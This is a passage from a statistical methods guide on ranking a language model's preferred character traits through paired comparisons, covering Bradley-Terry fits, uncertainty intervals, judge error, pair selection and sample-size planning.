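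EigenBench uses this model with a separate tie parameter for each judge, since some judges call ties more readily than others. In one experiment with 20 personas as judges, the parameters ranged from 1.15 to 1.62, so evenly matched responses tied between 37% and 45% of the time. EigenBench also uses ties to handle position bias. Each judge sees every pair of responses in both orders, and if it prefers a different response each time, EigenBench counts both verdicts as ties. The same rule would work for traits if researchers ran each trial in both orders, which would double the number of trials.

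The treatment of neutral answers matters more when there are more of them. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) analyses the choices of 303 students in Vienna between six foreign universities. The students could answer "no preference", and about 11% of the answers were neutral. Counting each neutral answer as half a win gave almost the same estimates as a model with a separate category for them. London's lead over the least popular university was 0.982 by one method and 0.998 by the other.

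When Mahajan and colleagues asked language models direct questions with neutral options, each model gave a neutral answer between 48% and 100% of the time. In the dilemmas, some small Mistral models chose a neutral option nearly every time. Mahajan and colleagues dropped these answers and excluded only models that were neutral more than 99% of the time, so a ranking of sixteen values could rest on as few as 30 of the 3,000 dilemmas. They conclude that researchers should model neutral answers instead of discarding them.

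This suggests offering "no preference" as an option in a random subset of the trait test's trials. If a language model rarely picks it, forcing a choice in the other trials does little harm. If the model picks it most of the time, the ratings from forced choices reflect preferences too weak for the model to express when it can decline to choose.

### Thurstone's alternative

The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed an older model in 1927. It assigns each option an appeal that varies randomly from one occasion to the next, and the option with more appeal at that moment wins. If the variation follows a normal distribution with the same spread for every option, the probability of choosing i over j is Φ(s_i − s_j), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve and s_i and s_j are the options' strengths on a suitable scale. The Bradley-Terry model replaces Φ with a logistic curve, which has a very similar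 shape but slightly heavier tails.

In practice, Thurstone's model and the Bradley-Terry model are nearly interchangeable. For the worked example, Thurstone's model predicts 13.97, 13.97 and 17.02 wins, and the Bradley-Terry model predicts 14.05, 14.05 and 16.95. It would take many thousands of comparisons to tell which is closer to the truth. *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021) uses Bradley-Terry partly because its estimates are almost identical to Thurstone's and easier to compute. Bradley-Terry strengths also convert directly into Elo points.

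A more flexible version gives each option its own spread. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used it to study the preferences of 23 language models over 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. Every outcome x has an average appeal μ_x and a standard deviation σ_x, and

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

A large σ could describe a trait whose appeal depends heavily on the user's message. "Playful" might win easily when someone asks for a birthday poem and lose easily when someone asks about a tax form. If each trait has only a single strength, such a trait is rated as middling in every comparison.

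With this extra flexibility, a trait can rank above another yet do worse against a third. Suppose "playful" has an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 3, while "gentle" and "formal" have averages of 1 and 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5 each. "Playful" ranks first and beats "gentle" 63% of the time. But it beats "formal" only 74% of the time, while "gentle" does so 92% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model can't produce this pattern, because the higher-ranked of two traits always has the better chance against any third. Separate spreads still can't produce a cycle, because the trait with the higher average always wins more than half the time.

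Separate spreads also double the number of quantities to estimate, from one per trait to two. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026), which fits this version to a language model's choices between educational scenarios, made 102,960 requests, ten for each of 10,296 pairs. That is the number of pairs 144 traits produce, and about four times the data that Maiya and colleagues collected. With two or three comparisons per pair, a trait's spread would be hard to distinguish from chance, so the simpler Bradley-Terry model is more sensible for a study of that size. A researcher who suspects that some traits depend on the type of request can test this more directly by fitting separate ratings for, say, coding questions and personal ones.

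## Putting uncertainty intervals on ratings and ranks

A Bradley-Terry fit gives each trait a single number, but rerunning the test with newly drawn pairs and user messages would give slightly different numbers. The standard error is the typical size of this chance variation. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors above and below the rating. If researchers repeated the study many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the rating that unlimited comparisons would produce. Maiya et al. and Krishna et al. published trait ratings without intervals, but readers can estimate them from the number of comparisons.

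### The standard error of a rating

If a trait such as "gentle" is evenly matched with its opponents and has 347 comparisons, the average per trait in the study by Maiya and colleagues, it should win about 173 of them, but the count will vary by chance. One comparison with win probability p has a variance of p(1−p), which is 0.25 for an even match. Over 347 comparisons, the variance is therefore about 87 and the standard deviation is 9.3 wins.

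The rating curve converts these surplus wins into points. A small increase in a trait's strength raises its expected wins per comparison by p(1−p) for each unit of log-odds, where p is its probability of winning. Over 347 even comparisons (p = 0.5), that makes about 87 wins per unit. One unit is 173.7 points, so each extra win raises the rating by about 2 points, and a typical surplus of 9.3 wins raises it by about 19.

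Statisticians call p(1−p) the information that a comparison carries. Adding it up over all of a trait's comparisons gives the general formula:

standard error = 173.7 / √(Σ p(1−p))

If all n comparisons are close to even, the sum is n/4 and the standard error is 347/√n.

This formula treats the opponents' ratings as known, although they are estimated from the same data. *Uncertainty quantification in the Bradley-Terry-Luce model* (Gao, Shen and Zhang, 2021) proves that the approximation works for large numbers of items even when most pairs are never compared, as long as each item has enough opponents and the strengths aren't too far apart. Earlier proofs needed much denser data, according to the survey *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026).

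The formula also matches published intervals. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026) uses listeners' choices to rank seven text-to-speech systems for Indian languages. For the top system, which had 46,023 comparisons, the formula gives a 95% interval of ±3.2 points, and the published interval is ±3.

The trait studies are far smaller. For evenly matched traits, their sizes imply these errors, in rating points:

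| | 25,000 comparisons | 10,256 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons per trait | 347 | 142 |
| Standard error of a rating | 19 | 29 |
| 95% interval on a rating | ±37 | ±57 |
| 95% interval on the gap between two traits | ±52 | ±81 |

The interval on the gap between two ratings is wider than the interval on either rating because both ratings contain errors. The variances of these errors add, so the standard error of the gap is √2 times that of one rating. With 10,256 comparisons, gaps smaller than 81 points will usually be hard to distinguish from chance. An 81-point gap corresponds to choosing one trait over the other 61% of the time.

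### Traits that nearly always win or lose

A comparison carries less information as its result becomes more certain, falling from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to about 0.01 at p = 0.99. Ratings at the top and bottom of a profile are therefore less precise than those in the middle. The table below assumes that a trait wins the same share against every opponent.

| Trait wins or loses | Standard error with 347 comparisons | Standard error with 142 comparisons |
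|---|---|---|
| 50% | 19 | 29 |
| 75% | 22 | 34 |
| 90% | 31 | 49 |
| 95% | 43 | 67 |
| 99% | 94 | 146 |

The last row is only a rough guide, because the error is no longer symmetric. A trait with a 1% chance of losing each of 142 comparisons would typically lose only once or twice, and each loss changes its rating considerably. Against opponents rated 1000, three losses would put it 666 points ahead, two losses 738 and one loss 860. With no losses, the rating has no finite value unless the fit includes a penalty. The interval for such a trait should extend much further above its rating than below it.

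### Errors on differences

Multiplying by √2 works for a trait study because the fit fixes the average of the 144 ratings, which leaves the errors of any two ratings almost uncorrelated. Some software instead fixes one item at zero and measures the others relative to it. Every other rating then includes the error of that item, so their errors are correlated.

Cattelan shows how much this matters using the Vienna students' choices between universities, with Stockholm's score fixed at zero. St. Gallen scored 0.325 and Milan 0.240, with standard errors of 0.043 and 0.044. Treating these estimates as independent gives a standard error of 0.062 for the gap, so they would be only 1.4 standard errors apart. The correct standard error for the gap is 0.043, which puts them 1.98 standard errors apart.

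Calculating the exact standard error of the difference between two ratings requires the covariance matrix, a table of how the errors of every two ratings vary together. For 144 traits it has thousands of entries, and few papers print it. Cattelan recommends publishing quasi-standard errors instead. Each item gets one number, chosen so that readers can combine any two as if the errors were unrelated and get nearly the right standard error for the difference.

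### The bootstrap

The formula assumes that the Bradley-Terry probabilities are correct and that the comparisons are independent. The bootstrap estimates the errors by resampling the recorded data, and researchers can adapt it when either assumption fails. For a study with 25,000 comparisons, the steps are:

1. Draw 25,000 comparisons at random from the recorded ones, putting each back before the next draw. Some will appear several times, and about 37% won't appear at all.
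2. Fit the ratings to this new data set, with the same position term, penalty and treatment of ties as in the main analysis.
3. Set the average rating to 1000 and save all 144 ratings.
4. Repeat the first three steps at least 1,000 times.
5. For each trait, take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of its saved ratings as the ends of the interval. For a gap between two traits, calculate the gap in every round and take the percentiles of the gaps.

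Like the formula, the bootstrap works poorly for extreme traits. If "methodical" lost only one of its 142 comparisons, about 37% of the rounds would leave out that loss, and the penalty would determine the rating in those rounds. The upper end of the interval would then depend on the penalty as much as on the data.

Resampling used to be slow for large data sets. In *How I Sped Up the ChatBot Arena Ratings Calculations*, Clayton describes cutting the time from 19 minutes to 8 seconds, partly by merging identical results and resampling their counts. Merging helps less in a trait study, where most pairs have only two or three comparisons, but a single fit to 25,000 comparisons is quick anyway.

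Sandwich standard errors don't require resampling. They replace the theoretical variance p(1−p) with the squared differences between the actual results and the predictions, so they remain valid in large samples even if the Bradley-Terry model is wrong. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) compared them with a bootstrap in simulations for a leaderboard of language models, and chose the sandwich errors because they gave narrower intervals in large samples. LMArena also calculates the intervals in Arena-Rank from a formula rather than a bootstrap. If the model is wrong, though, a valid interval measures only the uncertainty in the best-fitting ratings, and can't show whether a single order suits the data.

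Reshuffling the order of Elo updates can't replace the bootstrap, because it measures only the noise from update order. Averaging over many shuffles removes most of that noise but leaves the sampling error, which is at least about 19 points with 347 comparisons per trait.

### Responses that are not independent

The bootstrap steps above treat every comparison as independent evidence. This is reasonable if each trial uses a new user message and a randomly drawn pair, but it makes the intervals too narrow if many trials share a message, because the message influences the choice. For example, a request to debug code may lead the model to choose "methodical" whichever trait it is paired with, so ten trials with that request provide less evidence about the model's general preference than ten trials with different requests.

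Suppose a study used only 50 messages for its 25,000 trials. Each trait would appear with each message about seven times. If results for the same trait and message had a correlation of 0.1, the variance of the rating would increase by a factor of about 1 + (7 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.6. The standard error would rise from 19 to 24 points, an increase that an ordinary bootstrap would miss.

The remedy is to resample whole messages. In each round, the researcher draws 50 messages with replacement and includes every comparison from each drawn message. ValueArena resamples single judgments, and according to its documentation, its intervals are too narrow when there are few scenarios. If one scenario happens to favour one model, resampling the judgments within it doesn't remove the advantage.

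Repeating trait pairs can cause the same problem. A researcher might run 25,000 trials on 1,250 pairs, with 20 trials each, so that each trait is compared with only about 17 others. If the model is unusually unlikely to choose "playful" over "structured", all 20 trials of that pair will reflect this. The rating of "playful" then depends heavily on which traits it happened to be paired with. Resampling whole pairs accounts for this uncertainty. It is unnecessary when every pair appears only a few times, and inappropriate when the study covers all pairs equally, because the study could not have drawn any other pairs.

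If user messages and trait pairs both recur often, researchers can run both versions and report the wider interval, though even that may be slightly too narrow. Both versions require a data file that identifies the user message and both traits for every trial.

Repeating a comparison exactly doesn't make the ratings more precise. Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a language model chooses its words. At temperature zero, the model always takes the most probable next word, so the same prompt produces the same reply, apart from small technical variations. If a researcher sent 2,500 prompts ten times each at temperature zero, applying the formula to all 25,000 replies would give a standard error of 19 points. The correct standard error is 59 points, because only 2,500 of the comparisons are distinct.

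Asking the judge again about the same reply has a similar limit. Maiya and colleagues ran their judge at temperature 0.1, where it will usually repeat its first verdict. Even at a higher temperature, repeated verdicts would reduce only the judge's random errors, and the model's choice would still count as one observation.

### From rating intervals to rank intervals

A trait's rank depends on its own rating and on every other trait's, so a rating interval doesn't directly give a range of ranks. Arena, the leaderboard whose ratings Arena-Rank calculates, uses a simple rule for the conversion:

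- best possible rank = 1 + the number of competitors whose intervals lie entirely above this one
- worst possible rank = 1 + the number of other competitors whose upper ends exceed this one's lower end

LMArena's published sample output for ten leading language models shows how wide a model's range of possible ranks can be. Grok 4 was third, with a rating of 1093 and an interval from 1078 to 1108. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro's interval lay entirely above Grok 4's, so Grok 4's best possible rank was second. Seven of the other nine models had intervals that reached above 1078, so its worst possible rank was eighth. Gemini 2.5 Pro's interval, from 1118 to 1131, overlapped with none of the others, so its only possible rank was first.

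These ratings were precise by the standards of trait studies. Gemini 2.5 Pro's standard error was 3.3 points, which would take about 11,000 near-even comparisons to reach. If 144 traits are spread evenly over 1,000 points, the rule gives a trait in the middle a range of about 21 ranks when each trait's interval is ±37 points, and about 33 ranks when it is ±57.

Real profiles are probably more crowded in the middle, so the same error in points moves a trait past more neighbours there. This may contribute to Krishna and colleagues' finding that models differ most in the middle of the rankings. Across their nine models, the standard deviation of a trait's rank averaged 22.5 places for traits ranked 51 to 100, compared with 9.2 at the top and 15.7 at the bottom.

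Sampling error alone would produce a weaker version of this pattern. If the ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 150 points, 142 comparisons per trait leave a rank error of about 12 places in the middle of the ranking and about 5 near tenth place. Chance would then account for roughly a quarter of the variance between models in the middle ranks. It would not explain the rest, so the finding probably holds in a weaker form.

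Bootstrapping the ranks themselves, by ranking the traits in every round and taking percentiles, fails when the true values are close together. *Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets* (Chandra and Xie, 2025) explains that ranks jump in whole steps and that the usual bootstrap theory doesn't cover such quantities.

As an extreme case, suppose a model has almost no preferences, so the true ratings of all 144 traits differ by tiny fractions of a point. One trait will come first by luck, and its true rank could be anything from 1 to 144. But the trait starts every bootstrap round with its inflated rating, so its percentile interval would run from 1st to about 47th and would miss the true rank about two times in three.

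### Testing thousands of pairs at once

A 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value, and a profile of 144 traits has 10,296 pairs to compare. If a model had no preferences, testing every pair separately at the 5% level would produce about 515 false differences. Readers tend to notice the largest gaps, which are the most likely to be exaggerated.

Arena's rule is stricter than a separate test of each pair, because two intervals can overlap even when the gap between the ratings is significant. But it isn't strict enough for 144 traits with ordinary 95% intervals. If all the traits were equally attractive, almost a quarter of them would still have an interval that didn't overlap at least one other trait's interval.

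Simultaneous intervals are wide enough that all of them are correct together in 95% of studies. Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues (2024), in *csranks*, provide software for calculating them from a set of estimates and their covariance matrix. The basic method is:

1. Simulate thousands of sets of random errors for the 144 ratings, using the covariance matrix from the fit.
2. In each set, divide the difference between every two errors by its standard error, and save the largest result, ignoring the sign.
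3. Find the value that 95% of these saved results stay below. This is the critical value.
4. Call two traits different only if their gap exceeds the critical value times the standard error of the gap.
5. For each trait, count the traits that are significantly above it and those significantly below it. Its best possible rank is 1 plus the first count, and its worst is 144 minus the second.

If all ratings are equally precise, the critical value for comparing every pair of 144 traits at once is about 4.45, compared with 1.96 for a single pair. This raises the gap needed to separate two traits from 52 to 117 points in a study with 25,000 comparisons, and from 81 to 183 points in one with 10,256. In the evenly spread profile, a middle trait's interval would then cover 33 ranks in the larger study and 53 in the smaller one.

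A researcher who chose a single trait to study before seeing the results can use a smaller critical value. Step 2 then includes only that trait's 143 pairs, and the critical value falls to about 3.4. The necessary gap in the larger study is then 89 points. This is invalid if the researcher chose the trait because it ranked first, since choosing that way tends to pick traits whose ratings are high partly by chance.

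For a claim about a model's top ten traits, Chetverikov and colleagues offer a confidence set that contains all of the true top ten with 95% probability. The set will usually have more than ten members, and a larger set means weaker support for the claim. They also describe a stepwise version of the rank intervals, which finds the clearest differences first and then tests the remaining ones again. This can narrow the intervals without making them less reliable.

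Some other corrections make the intervals much too wide when there are 144 traits. Chiang and colleagues used the chi-squared distribution to build a single confidence region for all the ratings together, then took each rating's interval from the region's edges. They noted that this makes the intervals conservative, and they also reported uncorrected ones. With 144 traits, each corrected interval would extend about 13 standard errors on either side, or ±244 points in the larger study, and hardly any two traits would be distinguishable.

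### Errors that no interval contains

All these intervals describe the variation that would disappear with more data. They don't include systematic error, which more comparisons wouldn't reduce. In a trait study, the most obvious source of systematic error is the judge.

Suppose the judge names the wrong trait in a fraction e of replies, whichever trait the model adopted. If the model chooses a trait with probability p, the recorded share of wins is

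p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

With e = 0.1, a true preference of 95% becomes 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 86%. The rating gap that corresponds to these shares falls from 511 to 315 points. The compression is stronger for larger gaps:

| True share | Recorded share | True gap | Recorded gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58% | 70 | 56 |
| 75% | 70% | 191 | 147 |
| 95% | 86% | 511 | 315 |
| 99% | 89.2% | 798 | 367 |

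Even a model that always chose the same trait would appear to choose it only 90% of the time, which corresponds to a rating gap of 382 points. More comparisons would narrow the interval around this compressed gap, so a large study's interval could exclude the true gap even at a high confidence level.

The real error rate for trait judgments is unknown. In Chiang and colleagues' data, GPT-4 agreed with experts on which of two chatbot answers was better in 76% to 81% of cases. The two experts agreed with each other in only 79% to 90% of cases, so much of GPT-4's disagreement with them wasn't error. Choosing the better answer is also more subjective than recognising a playful reply, but some trait pairs, such as "tactical" and "strategic", may be just as hard to judge. At an error rate of 20%, the 511-point gap would shrink to 210 points.

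Evenly distributed errors like these shrink the rating gap between two traits but keep their true order. A judge that favours particular traits can change the order. If "structured" should win half its comparisons, but the judge wrongly gave it 10% of those it should have lost, it would win 55% of the time and gain about 35 points. Krishna and colleagues list bias in the judge as a limitation, and Maiya and colleagues recommend human raters and replication with other judges. Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. ValueArena's documentation warns that a bias shared by all its judges is still mistaken for the truth.

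If people label a sample of the replies, a researcher can use their labels to estimate e and then reverse the formula to get the true share, (recorded share − e)/(1 − 2e). The sample has to be large, because when a preference is strong, a small error in e can greatly change the estimated rating gap. If the judge disagreed with people on 20 of 200 replies, the 95% interval for e would run from about 6% to 14%. A recorded share of 86% would then be compatible with any true gap of about 400 points or more.

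## Choosing the traits, the pairs and the number of comparisons

A trait's rating is relative to the other traits on the list, so a different list gives a different profile even if the language model stays the same. Suppose a researcher adds ten unattractive traits, each rated 400, to a list of 144 traits that average 1000. A typical trait on the original list beats the added traits 97% of the time, so its overall win rate rises from 50% to 53%. If the researcher then shifts all the ratings to bring the average back to 1000, every original trait also gains 39 points.

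Adding a trait can change the rating gaps between the old traits, because real choices fit the Bradley-Terry model only approximately. If they fit it exactly, the gaps would stay the same, since the odds for each pair would depend only on the strengths of its two traits. Suppose "gentle" and "playful" each win 10 of their 20 comparisons with each other, which gives them equal ratings. The researcher then adds "formal", which loses to "gentle" 19 to 1 and to "playful" 15 to 5. Refitting the model puts "gentle" 56 points ahead of "playful", although the results between those two haven't changed.

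Adding one trait affects the order much less on a list of 144 than on a short list, but adding a group of similar traits can still change it. To compare profiles from two lists, a researcher can refit each profile using only the comparisons between traits that appear on both lists.

### What belongs on the list

The list that Maiya and colleagues used includes groups of near-synonyms, such as "structured", "systematic" and "methodical", or "academic", "scholarly" and "intellectual". Their ratings tend to rise and fall together. If a model tends to give orderly answers, three of its top ten traits may reflect that single tendency, and a reader who counts them separately will overestimate how much the profile reveals.

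Comparisons between near-synonyms are also hard to judge. A systematic reply is usually methodical too, so the result may depend mostly on which word came first in the prompt or on the judge's habits. A few synonyms are still useful as a check. If "systematic" and "methodical" are 200 points apart after 25,000 comparisons, the gap is unlikely to be chance, and the model or the judge is probably reacting to the words themselves.

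Opposite traits provide another check. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) examines which traits models associate with speakers of Standard American English and African American Vernacular English. Its 12 traits form six opposite pairs, such as politeness and rudeness, and a correlation shows whether higher scores for one trait go with lower scores for its opposite. The 144-trait list allows the same test across several models, with pairs such as "patient" and "impatient", "humble" and "arrogant", or "precise" and "approximate". One model's profile is weaker evidence, because a model that prefers medium-length answers could reasonably rate both "verbose" and "concise" low.

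Some words on the list have more than one meaning. "Cool" can mean aloof or relaxed, and "critical" can mean analytical or fault-finding. If the model acts on one meaning and the judge looks for the other, the judge will record the wrong winner. Replacing such words is easier than correcting for them later.

The list also has gaps. Maiya and colleagues quote Anthropic's aim of giving its models traits like "curiosity, open-mindedness, and thoughtfulness", but the list includes "curious" and not "open-minded" or "thoughtful". "Honest" is missing too, although one of the constitutions they wrote for training (lists of first-person statements about an assistant's character) describes a direct and honest assistant. A profile can't show whether training made a model more honest if no trial offered that trait.

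To avoid such gaps, a researcher can build the list from the specification, the developer's document on how a model should behave. *How AI Systems Think About Education* used a similar method, starting with 48 principles for AI in teaching that a panel of educational experts had produced. It turned each principle into three scenarios (one that follows it, one neutral and one that violates it), for a total of 144. If a specification requires honesty, the matching traits might be "honest", "diplomatic" and "evasive".

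According to the study, using three versions helps prevent models from picking whatever sounds correct. This seems doubtful, because the approved answer is obvious when one option follows a principle and the other violates it. Comparing two approved traits, such as "honest" and "supportive", reveals more because neither is the obvious answer.

### Complete rounds and random pairs

A complete round compares every pair of traits equally often. N traits form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so there are 45 pairs for ten traits, 435 for 30 and 10,296 for the full list of 144. *How AI Systems Think About Education* ran a complete round of its 144 scenarios, with five questions in each order for every pair.

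*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) refines the complete round by using several prompt wordings for every pair and labeling the options with random letters instead of always using A and B, so that a bias toward "A" can't systematically help one option. The number of answers needed grows quickly. Ten traits with three wordings, two orders and ten answers to each prompt already require 2,700 answers.

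Random pairing is the usual choice for long lists of traits. If 25,000 trials each draw one of 10,296 pairs at random, each pair gets 2.4 comparisons on average. About 9% of pairs never come up, and only about two pairs have ten or more comparisons. These comparisons are still enough to estimate ratings, because each trait is compared with most of the others.

Random draws also give some traits more comparisons than others, typically between 310 and 384 per trait in a study of this size. A researcher can even this out without adding comparisons by drawing the pairs in rounds. In each round, the researcher shuffles the 144 traits and splits them into 72 pairs, so every trait appears once.

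### Adaptive pairing

A near-certain comparison, such as "structured" against "foolish", carries little information, so adaptive pairing uses the results so far to choose pairs whose outcome is less predictable. The procedure that Mazeika and colleagues used for their preference study works like this:

1. Draw a random set of pairs in which every option appears the same number of times. Mathematicians call this a random regular graph.
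2. Ask the language model about these pairs and fit Thurstone's model to the answers.
3. Among the pairs not yet used, keep those whose estimated averages are close together and whose options have appeared in few pairs so far. If too few pairs qualify, loosen both limits.
4. Ask about a random batch of the remaining candidates. If there still aren't enough to fill the batch, add random unused pairs.
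5. Refit the model and return to step 3, until the planned number of rounds is complete.

By default, every option starts in two pairs. Step 3 keeps pairs that are both in the closest 10% by estimated average and in the lowest 20% by number of earlier appearances. Each batch contains 500 pairs. For 500 options, the procedure used 8,965 pairs, about 7% of the 124,750 possible pairs. The model answered 20 times for each pair, ten times in each order.

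Mazeika and colleagues report that this procedure is more accurate than random pairing for the same number of questions, but they don't say by how much. The information in a comparison, p(1 − p), suggests an upper limit on the gain in a trait study. If the ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 150 points, comparisons between randomly paired traits have an average information of 0.193, compared with 0.25 for an even match. Perfect pairing would therefore give at most about 30% more information per comparison. With a standard deviation of 300 points, the limit is about 90%, so adaptive pairing is mainly worth using for models with strong preferences.

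Maystre and Grossglauser found a simpler method that performs as well as the best adaptive ones and much better than random pairing, with a tiny fraction of the computation. It repeatedly sorts the whole list with the Quicksort algorithm, which picks one item at random, compares all the others with it, splits them into winners and losers, and sorts each group the same way. Sorting 144 traits once takes about 1,030 comparisons, so 25,000 are enough for 24 sorts. A Bradley-Terry fit can then combine all the results.

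### What adaptive pairing loses

Adaptive pairing is designed to find an order, so it collects little evidence about whether a single order exists. Detecting a cycle among three traits requires results for all three pairs, and a study that covers a random fifth of all pairs has these for only 0.8% of triples. Mazeika and colleagues' procedure would cover more triples of traits with similar ratings, but choices between such traits are close to even, so chance alone often produces cycles. The procedure would rarely test the most surprising kind of cycle, in which a trait near the bottom regularly beats one near the top.

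Quicksort has a stricter limitation, because a single sort can never record a cycle. If "gentle" beats "methodical" and "playful" loses to it, the sort puts "gentle" and "playful" into different groups and never compares them. If both beat "methodical" or both lose to it, the sort may compare them later, but neither result can complete a cycle. Cycles can appear only when a researcher combines several sorts.

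Comparing mostly close neighbours also makes the rating gaps between distant traits uncertain. In the extreme case, where each of 144 traits is compared only with the traits next to it in the ranking, the gap between the top and the bottom is the sum of 143 small gaps, each with its own error. The standard error of that sum can be up to 12 times as large as with the same number of comparisons spread over the whole list. Real adaptive designs include some distant pairs, so the effect is smaller, but it still matters for measuring how strongly a model avoids the lowest-ranked traits.

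Mazeika and colleagues describe an optional last step that predicts winners for pairs the language model was never shown, adds the sufficiently confident predictions to the data, and repeats the fit. A trait study should leave this step out. The added predictions always agree with the existing ranking, so they would make the choices look more orderly than they are and the intervals narrower than they should be.

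A sensible compromise is to use part of the trials, perhaps a fifth, for randomly drawn pairs and keep them out of the fit to test how well the ratings predict new choices. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, the fitted rankings predicted an average of 94.4% of held-out choices. This accuracy depends on which pairs are tested. Random pairs include many easy ones, but adaptively chosen pairs tend to have similar ratings. The ratings would predict far fewer of those choices, so testing on them would make a good fit look poor.

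For a list of about 30 traits, comparing every pair is practical and keeps all later analyses possible. For 144 traits, the safest general choice is to pair traits at random, with each trait appearing equally often. Adaptive pairing makes sense when only the order matters and good evidence already shows that a single order fits the choices.

### Both orders of every pair

However the pairs are chosen, each trait should come first in the prompt about as often as it comes second. When a pair is compared several times, the simplest rule is to use an even number of comparisons and split them equally between the two orders. With only one or two comparisons per pair, picking the order at random for each trial roughly balances the two positions for each trait. A trait with 347 comparisons would then usually come first in 155 to 192 of them.

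Mazeika and colleagues found that averaging over both orders made their fitted rankings considerably better at predicting new choices. They interpret position bias as a way for models to express indifference. For example, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but it always chose the money when the amount was $10,000 and always chose the car when it was $1,000.

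The example doesn't establish that interpretation, because a constant lean toward "A", unrelated to indifference, would produce the same answers. Such a lean would decide close choices and have no visible effect on clear ones. Under either explanation, the practical advice is to average over the two orders, which turns "always A" into an even split.

### How many comparisons a gap requires

The number of comparisons needed depends mainly on the smallest rating gap the study should be able to detect. Power is the probability of finding a statistically significant difference when the true gap has a given size, and researchers commonly aim for 80%. At the 5% significance level, 80% power requires a true gap of 2.80 standard errors, the sum of 1.96 for significance and 0.84 for power.

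If each trait has n comparisons, the standard error of a gap is √2 × 347/√n. A study with N traits and T comparisons in total gives each trait n = 2T/N of them. Setting the gap D equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for T gives about 946,000 × N/D². An exact calculation for evenly matched traits replaces N with N − 1, which matters only for short lists:

T = 4(N − 1) × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (173.7/D)² ≈ 946,000 × (N − 1)/D²

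The number of comparisons needed is proportional to the number of traits and inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so detecting a gap twice as large takes a quarter as many comparisons.

| Traits | Pairs | Comparisons to detect 50 points | Comparisons to detect 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 144 | 10,296 | 54,000 | 13,500 |
| 30 | 435 | 11,000 | 2,700 |
| 10 | 45 | 3,400 | 850 |
| 2 | 1 | 380 | 95 |

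A gap of 50 points means the model chooses the higher-rated trait 57% of the time. A study with 25,000 comparisons of 144 traits has a 48% chance of detecting such a gap between two given traits. The chance falls to 23% with the 10,256 comparisons that Krishna and colleagues collected for each model.

A full profile takes more comparisons than a narrow question needs, as the bottom row of the table shows. Someone who only wants to know whether a model prefers "concise" to "verbose" can compare those two directly 380 times.

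All these figures are minimums, because they assume even matches, a perfect judge and no position bias. Each departure raises the cost:

- If the ratings have a standard deviation of 150 points, random pairs carry less information and the study needs about 30% more comparisons.
- If the judge names the wrong trait in 10% of replies, a true gap of 50 points looks like 40. The 54,000 comparisons become 85,000.
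- If the model favours the first option by 400 points, the study needs about three times as many comparisons. A position term in the fit corrects the estimate but can't restore the lost information.
- If the researcher looks for differences among all 10,296 pairs at once, instead of testing one pair chosen in advance, the stricter critical value raises 54,000 to about 193,000.

Temperature seems to matter less. Mazeika and colleagues refitted the preferences of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini at several temperatures and found correlations above 0.99 between the results. Changing the number of answers per question affected GPT-4o's results more.

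A model tested before and after training may show weaker preferences the second time. In *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents and had them choose between two items at a time from a set of 500. They measured decisiveness, which is 0 if every choice is a coin flip and 100 if every choice is certain. With the usual training method, Qwen3-14B's decisiveness fell from 65.3 to 33.4.

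If all pairs were equally lopsided, those figures would correspond to gaps of about 270 and 120 points. Detecting the same preference after training would then take about five times as many comparisons. Training can also strengthen preferences, as it did for Maiya and colleagues, but the planned number of comparisons should allow for training that weakens them.

### Many pairs or many repeats

A fixed number of comparisons can cover many pairs once each or a few pairs many times each. In practice, covering many pairs is better for ranking, because the language model's unusual choices on particular pairs then tend to cancel out. The two designs would estimate the ratings about equally well if the Bradley-Terry model held exactly and each trait were compared with a good mix of others.

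Repeats are better for testing whether the choices are coherent, because that depends on which trait wins each pair. Suppose a model chooses "calm" over "patient" 60% of the time. With three comparisons, "patient" wrongly comes out ahead 35% of the time. With 20, it leads 13% of the time and ties 12% of the time. With 100, it leads less than 2% of the time. At two or three comparisons per pair, a 144-trait study will contain many cycles that are only noise.

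Comparing every pair 100 times would take more than a million trials for 144 traits, 43,500 for 30 and 4,500 for ten. A study can therefore rank a long list of traits and test the coherence of a short one, but it can rarely run enough trials to do both with the same traits. Each repeated comparison should use a new user message.

### A plan for ten traits in a specification

One of the constitutions that Maiya and colleagues wrote describes a "loving" assistant. Its statements call for compassion, kindness, empathy, warmth, encouragement, calm, patience, support, optimism and respect. Suppose a developer has trained a model on this text and wants to know whether the model now favours those ten qualities. The 144-trait list includes adjectives for eight of them but lacks "compassionate" and "kind".

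The developer needs to compare the ten traits with other traits, because if they were compared only with each other, their ratings would average 1000 whether the model liked all of them or none. The following plan uses 30 traits in total.

1. **Choose the comparison traits.** Ten are in tension with the specification: "indifferent", "detached", "critical", "anxious", "impatient", "demanding", "pessimistic", "argumentative", "sarcastic" and "arrogant". Another ten are ordinary virtues that the specification doesn't mention: "concise", "formal", "analytical", "practical", "creative", "direct", "curious", "humorous", "precise" and "structured".

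2. **Set the standard in advance.** Almost any assistant will prefer "kind" to "arrogant", so beating the undesirable traits proves little. A better standard is that each specified trait should be rated significantly above the average of the ten ordinary virtues. The developer should also decide how large a lead would matter in practice, since a very small one can be significant in a large study.

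3. **Run a pilot.** Two trials for each of the 435 pairs, one in each order, make 870. People then label 200 of the replies to estimate the judge's error rate, including plenty from difficult pairs such as "kind" and "compassionate". If people can't tell those two apart either, the developer should keep only one of them and pick a replacement.

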